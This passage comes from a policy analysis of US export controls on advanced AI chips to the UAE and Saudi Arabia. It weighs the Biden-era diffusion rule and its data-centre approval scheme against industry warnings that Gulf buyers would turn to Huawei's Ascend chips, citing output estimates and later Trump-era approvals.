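BIS had a reasonable security case for treating the two groups differently. American courts have more power over an American company than over G42, whose past dealings with China also made it harder to trust. BIS could revoke an American company's status worldwide for a violation in Abu Dhabi, a severe punishment for a company with data centres in dozens of countries. BIS also had good reason to approve companies one country at a time, because it had to judge each Gulf government's promises.

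Security is a weaker justification for the different rules on customer lists. A Chinese front company could have rented chips from an American cloud provider as easily as from G42, and BIS would have lost little by asking both for the names of their customers in Tier 2 countries.

The rule would have let American companies start sooner and use the best models, but an approved G42 could probably have installed more chips in the UAE than they could. The faster start might have mattered most, because Gulf customers needed computing power in 2025. Microsoft already had a working site in the region, while G42 would still have been waiting for the American and Emirati governments to agree on terms.

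### What became of the idea

No Gulf company or site appears to have obtained data-centre VEU status, although the evidence is indirect. BIS has to name approved operators in the regulations, and the list it published with the October 2024 rule contained only companies in China and India. Microsoft described its UAE approvals from the Biden era and from September 2025 as licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, up to a fixed number of chips each, without describing either as a VEU.

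The government had prepared to use the new categories. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025) announced codes that exporters could enter in the government's electronic filing system for shipments to Universal and National VEUs. But operators had only four months between the rule's publication and BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the rule.

The first large approval for G42 under President Trump was close to what the Biden rule would have allowed G42 to install as an approved operator. The 35,000 GB300s came to at least 1.26 billion TPP and may have exceeded the National VEU limit for the same quarter, which was 1.58 billion. Even so, the approval was much closer to that limit than to the much larger numbers announced in May 2025.

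BIS returned to approving companies in advance in July 2026, when it published its list of buyers in the UAE that could receive advanced chips without a licence. Companies apply to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion, as data centres had done to seek VEU status. The deadline for a decision is 30 days, the same as BIS had set for Universal VEUs.

The July rule in the Federal Register does not restore most of the limits. It sets no cap on chips, either as a share of a company's computing or as a fixed total, and it does not require FedRAMP High or regular lists of customers. It also leaves the addresses of G42 and Core42 blank, whereas BIS would have approved a National VEU for particular data centres. The two governments may have agreed on security terms elsewhere, but the public can check much less than it could have under the 2025 conditions.

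BIS kept the distinction based on a company's home country and made it stricter for G42. Under the Biden rule, G42, if approved, could have remained an Emirati company while its chip limit rose automatically until 2027. Under the 2026 list, it must become an American company by April 2027 or apply again, a deadline the listed American companies do not face.

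## Whether restriction risked pushing the Gulf towards Chinese suppliers

American technology companies warned that the cap and the slow licences would make the supply of Nvidia chips unreliable and push Gulf buyers to China, most likely to Huawei, which sells AI chips under the name Ascend. They said the United States would then lose the sales, along with any say over who used the data centres.

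In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), written about a draft of the diffusion rule, Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of the cloud company Oracle, claimed that BIS would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80 per cent and hand it to the Chinese. A month later, in *America Last* (2025), he answered the objection that China's chips were too few and too weak. He argued that large economies would not stay out of the AI boom, and that buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. He also argued that foreign orders would help fund China's chip industry, so the rule would lead even poor Chinese chips to improve.

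In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published in February 2025, Microsoft argued that a cap could drive customers away long before their country reached it, because a bank or ministry choosing a cloud supplier wants to know that it can buy more computing in a few years' time. Microsoft said customers in Tier 2 countries, among which it named the UAE and Saudi Arabia, already had this worry. It called the rule a "gift" to China's AI sector and compared the danger to China's rapid rise in 5G telecoms. It wanted to drop only the caps and keep the security standards for data centres and the restrictions on how customers used AI.

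The limits on American cloud companies gave those customers some reason to worry. An approved company could place at most 25 per cent of its computing in Tier 2 countries and 7 per cent in any one of them, so Glueck calculated that it could reach the single-country limit in only three and a half countries. A company that did so in both the UAE and Saudi Arabia would have had 11 percentage points left for all other Tier 2 countries.

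Oracle, Microsoft and NVIDIA had an obvious commercial interest in the outcome. NVIDIA said the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Gulf officials were milder in public. The Emiratis complained mostly about the missile list and changing requirements, and Saudi Arabia was reportedly keeping open the option of using Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration took up part of the argument in May 2025, when its reasons for abandoning the rule included harm to diplomatic relations, according to the law firm blog CM Trade Law.

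Some defenders of strict controls conceded part of this. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term, but raised concerns about how Tier 2 countries would adapt over the years. Feith (2026), a former official on President Trump's National Security Council, told a Senate committee that computing power was China's main choke point in AI and that controls helped keep it that way. Yet he thought the administration had "some good reasons" to stop enforcing the diffusion rule.

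### How many chips Huawei could spare

Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, the year officials slowed the Gulf licences, according to the research group Epoch AI. China legally imported about a million Nvidia chips that year, roughly five for every one Huawei made. With that much demand at home, Huawei had few chips left to export.

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip output conflict. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary, told Congress in June that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, most of them for Chinese customers (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Epoch AI later put the total at 800,000. Kessler's figure was a forecast, and he may have underestimated how many chips Huawei could make from the foreign chip parts and memory it had stockpiled or smuggled in.

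Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose estimates Feith cited, measures output in equivalents of Nvidia's B300, a much stronger chip than the H100.

| Year | Source of estimate | Huawei's output | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Reports cited by Epoch AI | 200,000 | About 1 million Nvidia chips legally delivered to China |
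| 2025 | Kessler, in June | 200,000 | None given |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 800,000 | 4.5 million sold by Nvidia |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million (880,000 H100 equivalents) | 5.9 million from Nvidia (23 million H100 equivalents) |
| 2026 | Institute for Progress | 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents | 6.89 million B300 equivalents from the United States |

The two estimates for 2026 put Huawei's output at just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's and about 1 to 2 per cent of America's. On either estimate, Huawei could not have come close to taking 80 per cent of the global market.

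The Gulf needed only a small part of that market, though. Assuming that a 910B was about as powerful as Nvidia's A100, Huawei's whole output for 2024 came to:

200,000 × 4,992 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 63,000 H100 equivalents

Huawei could not have filled the three data centres that G42 was building for Microsoft, even if it had sent every chip it made that year. By 2026 it could have matched the diffusion rule's cap for one country with about 6 per cent of its output, which Beijing might have thought worth sending to an important partner. But Huawei could not have matched the 500,000 Nvidia chips that the Trump administration discussed with the UAE. If all were B200s, they would equal about 1.1 million H100s in computing power, more than Huawei's entire expected output for 2026.

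Forecasters also disagree about how quickly Huawei can grow. In 2025 the research company SemiAnalysis expected that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer of Huawei's processors, would soon have enough capacity to stop limiting Huawei's output. Epoch AI expects slower growth because it thinks the limit is now a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. It estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

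That also weakens Glueck's point about foreign orders, because Gulf money would not have solved a shortage of memory and chipmaking tools. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so Beijing would probably have backed Huawei even without the chip controls.

### Whether Chinese chips were good enough

Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026, can do about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 can do nearly seven times as much as the Ascend 950. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, so its customers probably get less of the advertised performance.

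Glueck was right that a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascends into one fast system, whereas the equivalent Nvidia rack links 72 chips. The extra chips use more electricity, but that matters less in countries with plentiful, cheap energy. However, Huawei was already short of chips, so asking it for twice as many made the supply problem worse.

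Epoch AI assumes that the better version of the Ascend 950 costs about $20,000, compared with $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. The B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can generate answers, so Ascends could be a sensible purchase for running a finished model, such as an Arabic chatbot for a Saudi ministry. But G42 could not have used them to keep pace with the leading American developers in training models, which was a large part of what the Emirati government wanted.

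### What Gulf buyers did

The best-documented offers date from July 2025, when Huawei approached potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand about buying its 910B AI chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Seeks AI Chip Clients in Middle East, Southeast Asia* (2025). Huawei was offering low thousands of the chips, and parties in the UAE had shown no interest, according to The Jerusalem Post's account of the same Bloomberg reporting. The 910B was already an old model. Huawei was making too few of the better 910C to offer it abroad, according to Stan's *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (2026).

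Huawei also offered potential customers remote access to a CloudMatrix 384 in China, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Looks to Sell Ascend 910B* (2025). That would have been a poor option for governments that wanted to keep sensitive data and computing in their own countries.

More than a year later, in August 2026, Stan reported that Huawei still had not completed a foreign sale of its Ascend chips. It had just bid to supply 2,008 of them to the Egyptian government. In September, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) listed Malaysia and Egypt among the markets Huawei was exploring, and said its next chip, the Ascend 960, would go on sale in 2027.

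The companies had warned that buyers who could not get American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers. The July 2025 offers were not a fair test of that warning, because the UAE and Saudi Arabia had recently struck deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips. Few buyers would have risked those deals for a few thousand 910Bs.

The evidence from 2024 is more informative, because American supply really was uncertain that year. G42 removed Huawei equipment from its data centres. It had begun cutting its Chinese ties before the slowdown, so the slowdown didn't cause the removal, but it didn't reverse it either. Saudi institutions kept more of their Chinese partners, though there is no public report that they replaced a delayed Nvidia order with Huawei Ascend chips.

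Chinese companies made more progress in cloud services and AI models. In September 2026 BytePlus, ByteDance's business cloud arm, said it would build its first physical cloud infrastructure in the Middle East with the Saudi telecoms company Mobily, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (2026). The same week, Tencent's cloud business received a licence to serve Saudi government and financial clients, and Humain announced an Arabic model commissioned from the Chinese developer MiniMax, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026). The Saudi communications minister discussed closer cooperation on AI and cloud computing with Huawei during a visit to Shenzhen, according to the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Communications Minister Meets with Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

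The timing of these deals complicates both sides of the argument. Humain already had permission to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, so a shortage of American hardware can't explain why it wanted a Chinese model. Selling chips to the Gulf did not keep Chinese software out. But the deals also show that hardware controls protect only part of America's position, because a Saudi developer can run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips.

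Dent (2026), in *Saudi AI Ambitions Create a U.S. Opening*, lists American partners for most of Humain's new projects, including a plan with AMD and Cisco for a gigawatt of AI infrastructure by 2030. Dent, a former Pentagon director for the Gulf, thinks Saudi Arabia clearly prefers American partners but is hedging because it isn't sure how committed Washington is to the region.

### What buying from Huawei would have cost

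A company that bought Huawei's Ascend chips would have risked losing access to American ones. In 2024 this risk was mostly informal, as US officials asked about Chinese equipment before approving large orders. BIS made it more explicit with new guidance in May 2025. CM Trade Law read the guidance as prohibiting anyone, American or foreign, from using, selling, exporting or financing the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D. The foreign direct product rule can apply to a Chinese chip in Riyadh if its makers used American software or equipment.

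Three thousand 910Bs, assuming each performs like an A100, also come to only about 950 H100 equivalents. Humain's November 2025 approval was for at least 79,600 H100 equivalents, more than eighty times as many.

Humain's commitments are the best evidence that scarcity gave Washington bargaining power. In October 2025 its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had given American officials detailed guarantees, including a promise never to buy Huawei equipment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). The Commerce Department approved chip exports to Humain three weeks later. Semafor reported that, as part of a deal to secure export licences, Humain also agreed not to let anyone train Chinese frontier models on its computers. That concession was real but fairly narrow, because Humain still planned to offer customers Chinese open models.

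Amin made his promise to the Trump administration, which had already abandoned the cap but still required a licence. The licence requirement alone therefore gave Washington bargaining power. A fixed cap could even have weakened its position, because a company that promises to drop Huawei wants chips in return, and officials would have had less to offer once the company's country had used up its allocation. They could still have offered a higher cap or approved-operator status, but only by deciding quickly, and their record in 2024 gave little reason to expect that.

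Buyers can also use Chinese offers to bargain with Washington. After Huawei's bid in Egypt, the US State Department began trying to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, according to Stan. Huawei's bid was tiny by Gulf standards, at about 1,000 H100 equivalents if all the chips were 950s. A Gulf government with a credible Chinese offer might get a similar response, and Huawei will be able to make more such offers as its output grows.

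### The diplomatic cost

Even if Gulf buyers had no other supplier, the restrictions could still have damaged relations. In September 2024 the Biden administration named the UAE a Major Defense Partner and agreed a framework for closer military cooperation and defence trade, as the Federal Register records. Officials reportedly approved Microsoft's chips that month, but they still had no settled policy for other large Gulf orders. Four months later the administration put the UAE under a default cap. Glueck noted that the rule put Israel in the same category as Yemen, and the UAE could have made a similar complaint.

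The two policies were consistent because they dealt with different risks. Washington wanted Emirati help against Iran but worried about Emirati companies' dealings with China. The Carnegie Endowment argues that deep economic ties with China make the Gulf states unwilling to align with the United States outside core security matters such as buying weapons. A defence agreement was therefore weak evidence of how an Emirati company would treat a Chinese customer. It was probably still hard for American diplomats to explain to Emirati officials why a trusted defence partner faced restrictions on AI chips.

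There is little sign that the restrictions did lasting damage. In 2025, the UAE pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States (Hawkins, *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*). Dent writes that the UAE supported the American side in the 2026 war with Iran and has publicly committed to Washington as its primary technology partner. When the US approved the chip sales in November 2025, the UAE's ambassador in Washington credited "sustained engagement between both governments" (Al Otaiba (2025), *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*).

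These friendly gestures may partly reflect relief that the cap was gone, and the UAE had strong reasons to stay close to the new president whatever it thought of the old one. Resentment may have been greater in Europe, where CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel "bitterly" slighted. Those countries were less used to being treated as a security risk than the Gulf states were, and they lost more under the rule.

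### The security terms after Biden

The Trump administration dropped the cap quickly but was slower to give up the other restrictions. In 2025 it approved chips for American companies' projects in the UAE. Microsoft's Brad Smith said at the time that his company had met "very strict conditions", Hawkins reported. Emirati companies such as G42 had to wait until November for approval.

G42's and Humain's terms are hard to compare with those of the Biden period because people familiar with the approvals declined to describe the security conditions. The wider agreements with both countries included terms against diversion to adversaries. The Commerce Department said BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still open. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (January 2026) urged Washington to codify its standards,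 arguing that this would encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese alternatives. The July 2026 rule that freed listed buyers in the UAE from chip licences did not codify those standards.

| Biden-era term | What happened to it by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licence for every shipment of the strongest chips | Kept for Saudi Arabia and most Emirati companies, dropped for listed buyers in the UAE |
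| National cap | Dropped without ever being enforced |
| American operator for the largest known shipment | Loosened, since G42 and Humain can buy for themselves |
| Pressure to remove Huawei equipment | Kept, at least in Humain's promise |
| Limits on training by Chinese customers | Kept for Humain in narrower form, then partly covered by the November 2026 rule on remote access |
| Published security standards for approved data centres | Replaced by conditions that are mostly secret |

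In June 2026 Feith told the Senate that the Trump administration had removed the restriction on renting chips remotely that Biden introduced late in his term, and had not replaced it. The replacement came in November.

The loosening of controls for the UAE does not prove that the earlier caution was mistaken. The Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) linked it to the country's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. That link does not show that G42 was a safe buyer in 2024, or that officials feared losing the company to Huawei in 2026. BIS also expected the change to save only about 50 licence applications a year, although a single application can cover thousands of chips.

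The companies' prediction about the cap was never properly tested, because BIS never enforced the cap. For most of the four months between its publication and its abandonment, the US had a new president who might remove it, so Gulf buyers had good reason to wait. The slowdown of 2024 was a better test, but it lasted months rather than years, and Huawei had almost nothing to export at the time. The lack of Ascend sales shows that a short period of restriction did not push the Gulf into buying Chinese chips. It is much weaker evidence about what a strict cap would have done by 2027, when G42 and others might have been planning their next data centres around US chips they were not sure they could get.
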